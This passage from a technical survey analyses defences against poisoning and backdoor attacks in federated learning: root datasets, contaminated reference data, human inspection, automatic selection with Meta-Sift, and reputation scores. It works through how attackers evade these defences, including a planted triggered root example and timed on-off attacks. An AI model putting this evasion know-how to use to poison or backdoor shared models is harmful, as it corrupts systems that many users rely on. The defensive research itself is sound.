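Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, distinguish two ways clients' data can differ. For an input x, such as a photograph, with label y, label skew is a difference in P(y), how common each label is, and feature skew is a difference in P(x), how common each kind of input is. In both cases P(y|x), the right label for a given input, is the same for everyone. The bias probability changes only the mix of labels, but a root dataset can also have feature skew. In the letter recognition task described earlier, it could have equal numbers of every letter and still contain only capitals. P(y|x) can also differ,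 as when people disagree about which words are abusive, and then no single set of labels represents everyone.

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) tested data with large differences in features, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in a semi-desert and a savanna in South Africa and in the Serengeti grassland in Tanzania. Ten clients held the pictures from each region, and six of the 30 clients were malicious. FLTrust reached 63.8% accuracy without an attack but only 43.0% under the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best with no attack, under label flipping and under the trimmed-mean attack, so using FLTrust lowered accuracy in all three cases.

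The camera test does not isolate the effect of features, because its root dataset had only 100 photographs for 151 categories and probably lacked many species as well as many backgrounds. Training also lasted only 200 rounds. The backdoor tests in *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) cover more kinds of difference, including how much data each client holds and how noisy it is, but they vary the clients' data, not the root dataset.

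A root dataset can also become unrepresentative after training begins, because the clients' data change and the root data do not. In the three-client example, clients with the rare kind of data have no influence when the root dataset lacks it. If they grow from 1% of the population to 30%, they still have no influence, and the shared model now fails almost a third of its users. If the operator also uses the root dataset to measure accuracy, the measured accuracy will stay high.

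None of these tests changes the clients' data during training, so they don't measure how quickly a root dataset goes out of date. The bias tests are a poor substitute because they give the server too many examples of one class while the clients' data stay balanced. When a group grows in the clients' data, the server instead has too few examples of that group.

### Larger, newer and divided root datasets

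The simplest remedy is a larger root dataset, because a larger random sample is less likely to miss a small group. This costs little if the operator can reuse its own training data, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did, but paying people to collect and label 1,000 examples costs about ten times as much as paying for 100. If the source itself is unrepresentative, adding more examples from it, or synthetic records based on those examples, will not fill the gaps.

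Only new data can correct for changes in the population. An operator could replace part of the root dataset at regular intervals, but each replacement takes labelling time and could introduce poisoned examples. Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, dividing the root dataset into subsets with different levels of trust and giving more influence to the more trusted subsets. An operator could then combine a small set checked by hand with a larger, more varied and less certain one.

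Rassou and Gonzalez's method, FoggyTrust, gives each group of similar clients its own root dataset. An intermediate server for each group runs FLTrust on that group's clients, and the central server averages the groups' results. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ten groups of ten clients. About half of each client's images came from one class, which was the same for every client in a group. Each group's root dataset had the same mix of classes as its clients' data.

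| Attack | Accuracy, FLTrust | Accuracy, FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Attack on Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Attack on trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Backdoor | 50.4% | 52.1% |

On CIFAR-10, FoggyTrust did much better than FLTrust under two attacks and slightly worse under label flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the worse result to FoggyTrust's small groups, where a few malicious clients matter more. However, FoggyTrust had ten times as much root data, with 100 examples for each of its ten groups, while FLTrust had 100 in total. Its gains may come partly from this extra data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups in a test on MNIST, FoggyTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, while FLTrust reached 95.2% with the same 100 examples in one set.

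The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak, because Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the 82% accuracy that FLTrust reached without an attack in the original tests. They suspect that Cao and colleagues used an undisclosed starting model or prepared the images differently.

FoggyTrust needs groups whose members are similar. In the camera test it held up better than FLTrust, falling from 64.6% to 60.3% under the trimmed-mean attack, but it still did worse than plain averaging. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that even pictures from one region differ in weather, camera position and time of day. DiverseFL needs no groups because it takes a sample from every client, but this requires each client to hand over raw data.

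Personalised models make skew less harmful. Each client keeps its own model alongside the shared one, as in the setting Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed. A client with rare data can then adapt its own model even if its updates have no weight in the shared one. But the shared model remains skewed, and new clients with similar data still start from it.

### Comparing clients with their own past

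KeTS, the method of Gangwal and colleagues, needs no root dataset. It compares each client's update with the same client's previous one, on the theory that an honest client keeps pulling the model towards its own data while a malicious client's updates change erratically. An unusual client is therefore not suspect as long as it is consistent. Each client starts with a score of 1. After each round in which it takes part, the server computes

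new score = max(0, old score − β × (1 − cosine + distance))

where the cosine and distance are between the client's two latest updates, and β is 0.1. If the cosine is negative, the score drops straight to zero. The server looks for gaps in the distribution of scores, averages the updates of the clients in the top cluster, and permanently excludes any client whose score reaches zero.

Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS on four datasets with uneven client data, 20% malicious clients and six untargeted attacks. KeTS beat FLTrust and three majority-based rules in every case, even though FLTrust had root data with equal numbers of examples from each class. KeTS's accuracy stayed above 82% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.8% and 63.3% for plain averaging without an attack. The server must store each client's last update, but the clients do no extra work.

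KeTS fails when an attacker's updates are consistent from round to round. In a sign-flipping attack, malicious clients train honestly and then reverse their updates, so each update resembles the same client's previous one. On Fashion-MNIST, this attack cut KeTS's accuracy to 30%, compared with 65% for FLTrust. KeTS would probably also miss PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in the same direction in every round, though Gangwal and colleagues did not test it. Their extended version of KeTS also compares each update with the previous change to the shared model, and it reached 73% accuracy under sign flipping. But it reintroduces the assumption that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

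Another problem is that the scoring formula never lets scores rise. An honest client whose successive updates have a cosine of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 loses 0.02 per round and reaches zero after 50 rounds, so longer training could gradually exclude honest clients. The main experiments lasted 30 to 50 rounds, compared with 1,000 to 2,500 in FLTrust's original tests.

KeTS may also exclude clients whose data change. In one experiment, malicious clients stopped attacking and began sending honest updates, and the sudden change of direction reduced their scores to zero. Gangwal and colleagues count this as successful detection, but an honest client whose data suddenly changed could look the same.

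*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the recent history of the shared model instead of each client's history. The server keeps the last 50 combined updates, finds the main directions in which they vary, and removes updates that lie too far outside those directions. This reference changes as the client population changes, though Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that it adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

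SpectralKrum performed poorly on very uneven CIFAR-10 data. Without an attack, its accuracy averaged over all rounds was 44.5%, compared with 57.8% for the geometric median, a majority-based rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. Under label flipping, the figures were 39.0% and 57.1%. SpectralKrum also took 1.3 seconds of server time per round, compared with 0.08 seconds for the geometric median.

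Attackers can also influence a reference built from past updates. Tripathi and colleagues tested an attack that gradually shifts the stored history, and SpectralKrum withstood it when two of the ten clients in each round were malicious. They warn that an attacker who tracked the server's reference directions in real time might succeed. Clients cannot shift a fixed root dataset this way, so an operator who revises one by hand can follow changes in the population without letting clients redefine what counts as normal through their messages.

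## Experiments with contaminated root data and human inspectors

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with skewed root data but not with poisoned root data. They acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root data are poisoned, which could happen if the operator collects them from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They argue that the dataset is small enough for an operator to have its own employees generate and label a clean one at little cost.

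This reply works better for some tasks than for others. Employees can type messages or write digits themselves, so no outsider touches the data. But they cannot produce tissue images from cancer patients, which make up one of FLTrust's six test datasets, so they can only check images that someone else supplies. Collecting data by hand also gives little protection against a dishonest employee. If 20 employees contribute five examples each, one of them controls 5% of the root dataset.

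Reusing old training data as root data still requires the old data to be clean. Perifanis and Pavlidis could reuse it because they assumed that the provider had trained its starting model on clean data. A company whose starting model was trained on scraped web pages cannot assume that.

When employees check the root data instead of creating it, the defence depends on how many poisoned examples they miss and how much damage those examples do.

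### How little contamination other defences tolerate

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested both contaminated root data and human inspectors. They studied five defences for centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data, so their results apply to federated learning only by analogy. Each defence needs a small clean dataset, which serves as the root dataset. They ran each defence with clean root data and again after mixing in some poisoned or mislabelled examples.

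| Defence | Purpose | Measure | Clean root data | Contaminated root data | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned training images | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 bad example in 100) | 50% |
| MNTD | Tell whether a model has a backdoor | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% (10 in 1,000) | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 in 1,000) | 97.4% |
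| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 in 1,000) | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% (20 in 100) | 69.99% |

AUC is the probability that the detector finds a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one.

The paper's abstract reports a dramatic deterioration when less than 1% of examples are poisoned, but only the I-BAU result is for less than 1%. The table gives only one contamination level for each defence, so it does not show the level at which the damage begins.

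Neural Cleanse and I-BAU fail because they retrain the model on the root data. Both add a reconstructed trigger to some root images, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore the trigger. A poisoned root image instead trains the model to respond to it. According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them.

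The detector's fall to 3.11% is the most striking result, but the exact figure is probably not typical. In another experiment in the paper, the detector's 100 root images were a random sample from data that were 5% poisoned, so about five should have been bad. The detector caught 45% of images poisoned by the same kind of attack, down from 89% with clean root data. So more contamination did less damage than the single bad image. In both cases, the detector did worse than deleting half the images at random.

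MW-Net was by far the most tolerant of wrong root labels. With a fifth of them wrong, it still kept more than half of its advantage over no defence. Its task resembles FLTrust's, since it learns how much weight to give each training example. But the wrong labels were random, so they did not all push the model towards the same mistake, the way images with the same trigger would.

### What professional labellers missed

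Zeng and colleagues then tested how well people can find poisoned images. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. Three people checked each dataset, and nobody checked more than one. A web page showed them each image with its label, and they had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

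The last column of the table, calculated from the reported error rates, gives the share of poisoned images that would remain after discarding everything an average inspector flagged.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Contamination left, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 11% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

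The inspectors were good at noticing mislabelled images, such as a cat labelled as a dog, but they rarely noticed attacks that leave the label correct and alter the image slightly. One such attack, a "clean-label" backdoor, hides a faint pattern in images of dogs so that the model learns to associate the pattern with dogs. The inspectors flagged about 14% of these images and 9% of the clean ones, so they did only slightly better than if they had flagged images at random.

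Even the better results leave about one bad image in 100, and the detector and MNTD failed at that level. In real sources, the share of poisoned images is probably far below 10%. Assuming the same inspector error rates, if an attacker had altered one image in 1,000 at the source, a root dataset of 100 inspected images would contain a bad one about 9% of the time for image-only attacks and 1% of the time for label changes.

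More inspectors would help catch label changes but would not help much with image-only changes. Suppose that three people check every image, the operator drops any image that at least one of them flags, and the inspectors' mistakes are independent. Fewer than one label change in 1,000 would get through, but 64% of the image-only changes still would, and the operator would lose a quarter of the clean images. In practice the inspectors' mistakes are probably not independent, since a well-hidden pattern is hard for everyone to see.

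Zeng and colleagues ran the trial only on CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and did not test how people would do with larger images or other subjects. A radiologist looking at a full-size scan might notice more, or might overlook a faint pattern among much more detail. The trial undermines Cao and colleagues' reply mainly where staff label or check material from outside, and it does not apply to root data that employees create themselves.

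### Selecting clean examples automatically

An operator could also let a program choose the root data from a larger, partly poisoned pool. The program can discard many clean examples because it needs only a few hundred, but all the ones it keeps must be clean. Zeng and colleagues adapted five existing outlier-detection methods so that each picked the 1,000 least unusual images. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, only one of the 60 combinations of method and attack produced a completely clean set, and 25 did worse than choosing at random. In one of those 25, every image the method picked from the attacked class was poisoned. That method compared images with a typical example reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data, so the reconstruction probably contained the attacker's pattern.

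Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to split the pool in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean images will do badly on images with wrong labels or unfamiliar patterns, so the best split should separate clean from poisoned. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually:

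1. It trains a model for one pass through the whole pool, with all images counting equally.
2. In a second pass, it also trains a small network that converts an image's loss into a weight. It adjusts this network so that the images with low weights have a high loss, and trains the model on the reweighted images.
3. It repeats this from different random starts, usually five times.
4. It crops, rotates, flips and blurs every image at random, weights the altered versions with each of the trained networks, and averages the results. Clean images tend to keep a high weight through such changes.
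5. It keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

Meta-Sift took about eight minutes to pick 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and none were poisoned under any of the 12 attacks. It did equally well on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three subsets of ImageNet. It also did equally well when Zeng and colleagues raised the poisoned share to 40%. Defences that used its selections worked about as well as they did with clean root data. For instance, I-BAU reduced the success rate of the same backdoor to 10.65% with Meta-Sift's selections and to 12.58% with images known to be clean.

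Both the repeated runs and the random alterations improve Meta-Sift's selection. In one test, it could select 5,170 images before the first bad one when it used five runs, but only 1,550 with a single run and 280 without the alterations. Across attacks and datasets, it could reliably select about 5% of the pool. At that rate, a root dataset of 100 images would need a pool of about 2,000, but the smallest pool in the main tests had more than 12,000.

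Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and added noise to disguise their images. Meta-Sift still selected only clean images, but the noise also weakened some of the attacks. The success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, fell from 100% to below 10%. The test therefore does not show whether Meta-Sift would catch an image-only attack that was both disguised and effective.

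Meta-Sift's selections may also be less representative than the pool. A rare but genuine image, such as a dog photographed from an odd angle, can have a high loss for the same reason as a poisoned one, and the method favours images on which the model's prediction is stable. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its selections are more consistent than random clean images. That may suit backdoor removal, but a root dataset of typical images would give honest clients with unusual data even less weight in FLTrust.

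### The majority assumption returns

Meta-Sift splits the images into two parts and keeps the larger one, so it assumes that fewer than half the images in each class are poisoned. A model trained on either the clean or the poisoned part does badly on the other, so a high loss shows that the two parts differ but not which one to keep. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned half the images, Meta-Sift's selections contained 24% to 63% as many poisoned images as a random choice would have.

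This is the honest-majority premise applied to examples instead of clients. Whether it is easier to satisfy depends on where the pool comes from. Zeng and colleagues argue that poisoning a majority is impractical, because an attacker targeting CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, would have to control 200 million of them. But the premise has to hold for each class separately. In a pool of 50,000 images, a class that makes up 1% of the pool has 500 images, so an attacker can match them by adding 500 bad ones, which is only about 1% of the whole pool. If the pool consists of samples from clients, fake clients can supply most of it, and the root dataset then no longer protects against a malicious majority.

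Federated methods that clean the clients' data have the same limit. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a defence for clients who jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Each client corrects its own data using a reference point shared by all clients. The method eliminated the backdoor when clean data predominated, but it needs most clients to have mostly clean data so that the reference point reflects clean data. According to the paper, many other defences also need each client's dataset to be mostly clean.

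### One bad example in FLTrust's root dataset

No published experiment appears to measure the effect of poisoned examples in FLTrust's root dataset, so the probable effect can only be inferred from the formula.

A bad root example affects the model only indirectly, by changing which clients the server trusts, because FLTrust does not apply the server's update to the model. This makes FLTrust safer than defences such as I-BAU that train on their root data, and it means contamination does the most harm when malicious clients are there to exploit it. However, FLTrust uses the root dataset in every round, so the same bad example can distort thousands of trust decisions.

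One mislabelled example in 100 can contribute much more than 1% of the server's update. With the usual loss function for classification, training on an example raises the model's output for its label in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and 1. At first, a model with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 10%, so clean and mislabelled examples have about the same effect. Once the model gives the right labels a probability of 99%, the gap is 0.01 for a clean example but still almost 1 for a mislabelled one. The mislabelled example then has about as much effect as the other 99 together. The same applies to an example with a trigger until the model learns the backdoor.

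In the original tests, the server trained on a random batch of 32 root examples in each round, or 64 for CIFAR-10. A given bad example appears in about a third of the batches of 32, where only 31 clean examples offset its effect.

| Model's confidence in the right labels | Bad example's share of the pull, all 100 examples | Its share in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% |
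| 99% | 50% | 76% |

For most real models, the bottom row overstates the bad example's share of the pull, because clean examples that the model gets wrong also pull hard. If the model gets five of the clean examples wrong, the bad example's share of the pull from all 100 falls from a half to about a seventh.

How much contaminated root data helps an attacker depends on the direction in which it shifts the server's update. Suppose a model has one parameter for ordinary accuracy, a second for the backdoor, and a third for something that can be learned from honest clients' data but not from the server's. A clean root dataset gives the update (1, 0, 0). An honest client sends (0.4, 0, 0.92) and a malicious one sends (0.2, 0.98, 0), so their trust scores are similar to those in the sketch experiment. If a root example with the same trigger adds x to the second parameter, the server's update becomes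 (1, x, 0).

| x | Trust score, honest | Trust score, malicious | Malicious share of the weight, half the clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 63% |

If the bad example contributes 1% as much to the server's update as the clean ones, it has little effect. At 20%, FLTrust gives malicious clients as much weight as honest ones, and above 20% it gives them more. Almost the whole malicious update lies in the direction of the backdoor, so a small tilt of the server's update in that direction greatly raises the malicious update's score.

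A bad example also lengthens the server's update. If the bad example contributed three times as much as the clean ones, the server's update and every rescaled client update in that round would be about 3.2 times as long.

The table shows the worst case, in which the bad root example and the malicious clients push the model in exactly the same direction. An insider who plants an example containing the clients' trigger could come close to this. An accidental labelling error would usually push in a different direction from the attack, because the model has many thousands of parameters. A few accidental errors in a root dataset are therefore probably tolerable, which fits MW-Net's result, but one deliberately planted example could have a large effect. These predictions come from a simplified model. A small experiment could test them by putting one, five and ten triggered examples into a root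 dataset of 100 and recording the attack success rate.

A loss test has a similar weakness. With one triggered example among 100, it can score a backdoored model higher than an honest one, not just fail to detect the backdoor. Suppose the honest model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.1% on that example and the backdoored model gives it 99%. The honest model's loss is then about 6.9 higher on that example, or 0.069 higher when averaged over all 100. If both models give the correct labels a probability of 99% on the clean examples, their average loss there is only about 0.01, so the triggered example determines which model scores better.

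### A defence built for mixed data

*A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) proposes DataDefense, a method that targets backdoors affecting only a rare kind of input. The server deliberately holds a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and knows only a few of them to be clean. It might get the others from user feedback, or ask annotators to make examples of an attack it expects, such as photographs of a politician with an insulting label during an election. The poisoned examples give the server information about the attack that a clean root dataset lacks.

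In each round, a detector ranks the server's examples by how likely they are to be poisoned, and the server marks a fixed fraction at the top as poisoned. It then weights each client using a formula that takes the loss of the client's model on the examples marked clean, its loss on those marked poisoned, and its distance from the current shared model. The server adjusts the formula so that the combined model predicts the stated labels of the clean examples but not those of the poisoned ones. It also retrains the detector every round, so the detector and the formula improve together.

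Purohit and colleagues report an attack success rate of at most about 15% under DataDefense, compared with at least 27% under the other defences they tested. Five examples were enough for nearly the full benefit. This is the most direct evidence that a server can use contaminated reference data. It does not show how FLTrust would perform when nobody suspects contamination, because DataDefense is given a rough estimate of how many of its examples are bad.

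The detector also relies on the shared model's predictions being correct, because it learns by comparing them with each example's label. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 10%, the detector learns to treat the example as poisoned, and at 90% it learns to treat it as clean. Once the model has learned a backdoor, it predicts the attacker's labels for poisoned examples, so the detector starts learning to treat them as clean.

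The operator must also set the fraction of examples to treat as poisoned and update it when new examples change the true proportion. If the fraction is set to 20% and no examples are poisoned, the server will treat a fifth of its clean examples as poisoned and favour clients whose models get them wrong. The detector uses features from a separate, already trained network instead of raw images, and Purohit and colleagues assume that the attack cannot corrupt this network. If the network learned from images on the internet, someone could have poisoned its training data too.

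## Reputation scores and how they fare when clients change behaviour

A reputation score keeps evidence from earlier rounds, so the server can treat a client that has looked suspicious 20 times differently from one that has looked suspicious once. This helps against attackers who are hard to recognise in any one round. It helps less against on-off attacks, in which a client behaves honestly between attacks to keep its score up.

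### How a score is built

A reputation system needs a starting value, some evidence about each client in each round, a rule for revising the score, and a use for it. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, describe a typical system, meant for operators of power grids, transport networks and factories that jointly train a detector of cyberattacks. Every client starts with a score of 1. After each round in which a client takes part, the server computes

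new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × s

where s is the cosine between the client's update and the trimmed mean of all the updates. The server halves s if the update is more than three times as long as the median update or less than a tenth as long. It uses the scores as weights in the average, together with the size of each client's dataset. It also uses them to choose participants. The clients with the highest scores get 70% of the places in each round, and a random draw from the others fills the rest.

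This formula is an exponential moving average. The latest round counts for 10% of the score, the one before it for 9%, and the one before that for 8.1%, so old behaviour gradually loses its effect on the score.

Other systems count instead. In adaptive model averaging, which Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed in 2019, the server classes each update as good or bad by comparing it with the combined update. For each client it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate of good updates is. If both counts start at one, the mean of the curve is

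(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

so a client with 20 good updates and five bad ones has an estimate of 21/27, or 0.78. The server uses the estimate as a weight and blocks a client once it is almost certain that the true rate is below one half.

Counting good and bad updates lets a long good record protect a client that later sends bad ones. After 100 good updates, a client can send 100 bad ones before its estimate falls to one half. Under the moving average, even a client with a perfect score falls below one half after seven bad updates, if each gives s = 0.

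### Where the evidence comes from

Both systems judge a client by its agreement with the others, so they still need an honest majority. FoolsGold, a method from 2018, instead distrusts clients that resemble one another. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) explains that fake clients run by one attacker share an aim, so their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest clients. FoolsGold can work even when most clients are fake, but only if the honest clients differ from each other.

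In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested FoolsGold against a backdoor attack with 20% of clients malicious. With evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, where honest clients also resemble each other, the attack success rate was 83%, compared with 86% without a defence. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, FoolsGold cut the success rate from 95% to 42% with evenly distributed data and from 93% to 28% with uneven data.

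Regatti and colleagues take the evidence from the server's own data. In ByGARS, every score starts at 0. When the clients' gradients arrive, the server makes a trial change to the model, using the current scores as weights. It measures the trial model's loss on root data and works out how raising or lowering each client's score would change that loss. It adjusts the scores, repeats the trial several times, and only then changes the real model. A faster version, ByGARS++, skips the trials:

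new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × ⟨h, v⟩

Here h is the client's gradient, v is the server's gradient on its root data, ⟨h, v⟩ is their dot product, and α is a step size that shrinks during training. If a client always reverses its gradient, its score becomes negative, and multiplying the gradient by the score recovers the right direction. In one CIFAR-10 test, all eight clients reversed their gradients, so a method that only excludes clients would have had nothing left to average. With reputation scores, the model learned about as well as it did without an attack.

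A negative score is useful only while the client keeps reversing its gradients. If the client starts sending correct gradients, the server reverses them. The convergence proof for ByGARS++ therefore assumes that each attacker's behaviour follows a fixed pattern throughout training, so it does not cover on-off attacks.

Reputation scores can also draw on clients' own tests. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), some clients report the current model's loss on their own data before each round. If the average loss is more than 25% higher than it was for the last approved model, the server restores that model and multiplies the score of each client that trained in the failed round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the participants' scores by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with higher scores are more likely to take part in later rounds.

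This method is compatible with secure aggregation because the server never looks at individual updates. The drawback is that every client in a bad round shares the blame. In the experiments, six of 12 clients trained in each round, so five honest clients lost reputation whenever the single attacker ruined a round. A malicious client could also lie about the loss, which nine clients report. One enormous figure would raise the average enough to cancel a good round.

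Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine three signals:

- the cosine between a client's update and the running average of that client's earlier updates
- the update's distance from the mean of all updates in the round
- how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are

The server gives more weight to whichever signals currently separate clients best. It reduces the weight of clients that score below a threshold and excludes those that score below half of it. An honest phone with a poor connection will score badly on the last signal, which does not measure poisoning.

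Sheikhi and colleagues' method, Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, combines a check on the current round with a record of past checks. The server measures each update's distance from the geometric median of all the updates. An update within a lower limit gets a round weight of 1, one beyond an upper limit gets 0, and one between the limits gets a weight between 0 and 1. A client's reputation score is a moving average of its round weights. The client's influence is its score multiplied by its current round weight, so both factors depend on how closely its updates agree with those of other clients.

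### Random errors and systematic ones

Averaging over many rounds reduces random errors in the evidence. Suppose the evidence is a cosine that averages 0.4 for an honest client and 0.2 for an attacker. Both vary from round to round along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. In a single round, the attacker scores higher than the honest client about 17% of the time. The moving average above reduces noise as much as a plain average of 19 rounds, so with it the attacker scores higher in only about one in 50,000 comparisons.

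Averaging does not remove a systematic error, and it makes the resulting mistake more likely. Suppose another honest client has rare data and its cosine averages only 0.1. It still scores higher than the attacker about 32% of the time in a single round, but only 2% of the time when scores are averaged. If the server excludes clients whose averaged score is below 0.15, it excludes this client after about 28 rounds and usually keeps the attacker. A server that stops collecting updates from excluded clients gets no further evidence about them, so the exclusion is permanent.

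Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, show that reputation scores closely reflect the errors of the filters that supply their evidence. They studied training that anyone can join in return for rewards, with 20 clients, six of them malicious. They measured how often several filters flagged honest and malicious clients, then used those rates to simulate each client's score. The table gives their results for a backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST with uneven client data. R2-NNM is their own filter. AutoDFL tests each update's effect on accuracy and loss, and the other filters compare updates with each other or with a reference model.

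| Filter | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Final score, malicious | Final score, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM | 96% | 26% | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| FLAME | 96% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| SSMTD | 97% | 47% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| AutoDFL | 49% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.97 |

AutoDFL missed half the attacks and left the attackers with a reputation score of 0.42. The paper's text reports scores of up to about 0.85 for AutoDFL's attackers, but the highest score for them in its results table is 0.42. DeepSight detected none of the attacks and left the attackers with a score of 0.76. Filters that often flagged honest clients also gave those clients low scores.

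R2-NNM blends each update with its nearest neighbours, then uses a version of Multi-Krum to select among the blended updates. Reputation affects how much each neighbour counts in the blend. Error rates were almost the same without reputation. With 100 clients instead of 20, the share of attackers caught fell from 96% to 86% with reputation and from 97% to 85% without it.

The simulation applies the same error rates in every round, so it represents attackers who never change their behaviour. In the underlying backdoor experiments, the attackers were active only between rounds 60 and 80. A dormant attacker would look honest until round 60, so its score just before the attack would be much higher than these final scores.

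### The on-off attack

Suppose a server uses the moving average with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and excludes clients whose score is below 0.5. Suppose it also detects every attack, giving it s = 0, and gives every honest update s = 1. A client with a score of 0.9 can still attack for five rounds in a row without being excluded.

| Rounds | Behaviour | Score after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Attack | 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 |
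| 6 to 20 | Honest | 0.58, rising to 0.90 |

The client can repeat this cycle indefinitely, attacking in a quarter of all rounds. If it knows the rule, it can attack before its score fully recovers, whenever the score would stay at 0.5 or above. This lets it attack in five of every 11 rounds, or 45%. If scores are also used as weights, each of these attacks gets between 56% and 60% of the weight of a client with a perfect score.

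An attacker can estimate how the server scored its update even if the server doesn't publish the scores. Clients receive the shared model every round, so the attacker can subtract one version from the next to find the combined update, then compare its own update with that.

Making the score change more slowly does not solve the problem. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the client can attack for 58 rounds and then needs 160 honest rounds to recover. A better remedy is to deduct more for a bad round than a good one restores. FLARE adds 0.05 after good behaviour and deducts 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so by this rule alone a client that attacks in one of every four rounds keeps the same score.

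| Rule | Share of rounds a client can attack without losing its place or its reputation |
|---|---|
| Moving average, excluded below 0.5 | 45% |
| Counting, blocked if the rate of good updates is below one half | 50% |
| × 0.85 after a bad round, × 1.2 after a good one | 53% |
| − 0.15 after a bad round, + 0.05 after a good one | 25% |

Under Assumpcao and Villas's rule, an attacker that alternates between good and bad rounds keeps a reputation score of at least 0.85, because a good round multiplies the score by 1.2, and 0.85 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1.

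Heavier penalties also lower the reputation of honest clients that are wrongly flagged. The server cannot tell false alarms from attacks, so a rule that tolerates attacks in up to 25% of rounds tolerates false alarms only up to the same rate. Multi-Krum and R2-NNM each flagged about 26% of honest clients in the experiment above, so honest clients would slowly lose their reputation if FLARE's additions and deductions relied on either filter.

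### When the record matters

An on-off attack does harm only if the server uses the update it has just recognised as malicious. Rahmati and Rahmati's server does, because it weights each update by the client's score from before that round. ByGARS++ has the same delay. Suppose the dot product is 1 for an honest gradient and −1 for a reversed one, α is 0.1, and a client with a score of 1 starts reversing its gradients. Its score stays positive for seven rounds, during which it undoes about as much progress as 3.4 full-weight honest updates would make. With α at 0.01, later in training, the score stays positive for 69 rounds. Regatti and colleagues shrink α so that noisy evidence near the end of training does not ruin honest clients' scores. They also shrink the model's steps, which limits the damage from late attacks.

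Hybrid Reputation Aggregation avoids the delay because a round weight of 0 cancels an update, however good the sender's record is. But the current round's check would have stopped that attack without a reputation score. Reputation also doesn't help against an attack that the check never detects, because the attacker's score never falls.

Reputation is useful against attacks that the check detects some of the time. Suppose the check flags half of an attacker's updates and a tenth of an honest client's. A server that keeps no record of past flags accepts half of the attacks throughout training. If it keeps one, the attacker's score settles around 0.5 and the honest client's around 0.9, so the server can exclude the attacker.

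Sheikhi and colleagues' results fit this account. Their experiment used traffic from a 5G test network and ten clients, seven of them malicious. The full method reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the current check alone and 78.5% for the reputation score alone. A reputation score without a current check is weak at first, because attackers can do a lot of damage before their scores fall.

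These figures need some caution. A geometric median cannot withstand a malicious majority whose updates all point in one direction, so the method probably succeeded because the attackers' updates did not. The result also depended on where the limits were set. Raising the upper limit from 7 to 20 cut accuracy to between 55% and 73%. The statistics are also unreliable, because the paper describes every comparison with another method as significant although six of its nine p-values are above 0.05. One of the six is for Krum, whose average accuracy of 24% is too far below the method's for the difference to be insignificant, given the reported variation between runs.

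### Tests with attackers who change their behaviour

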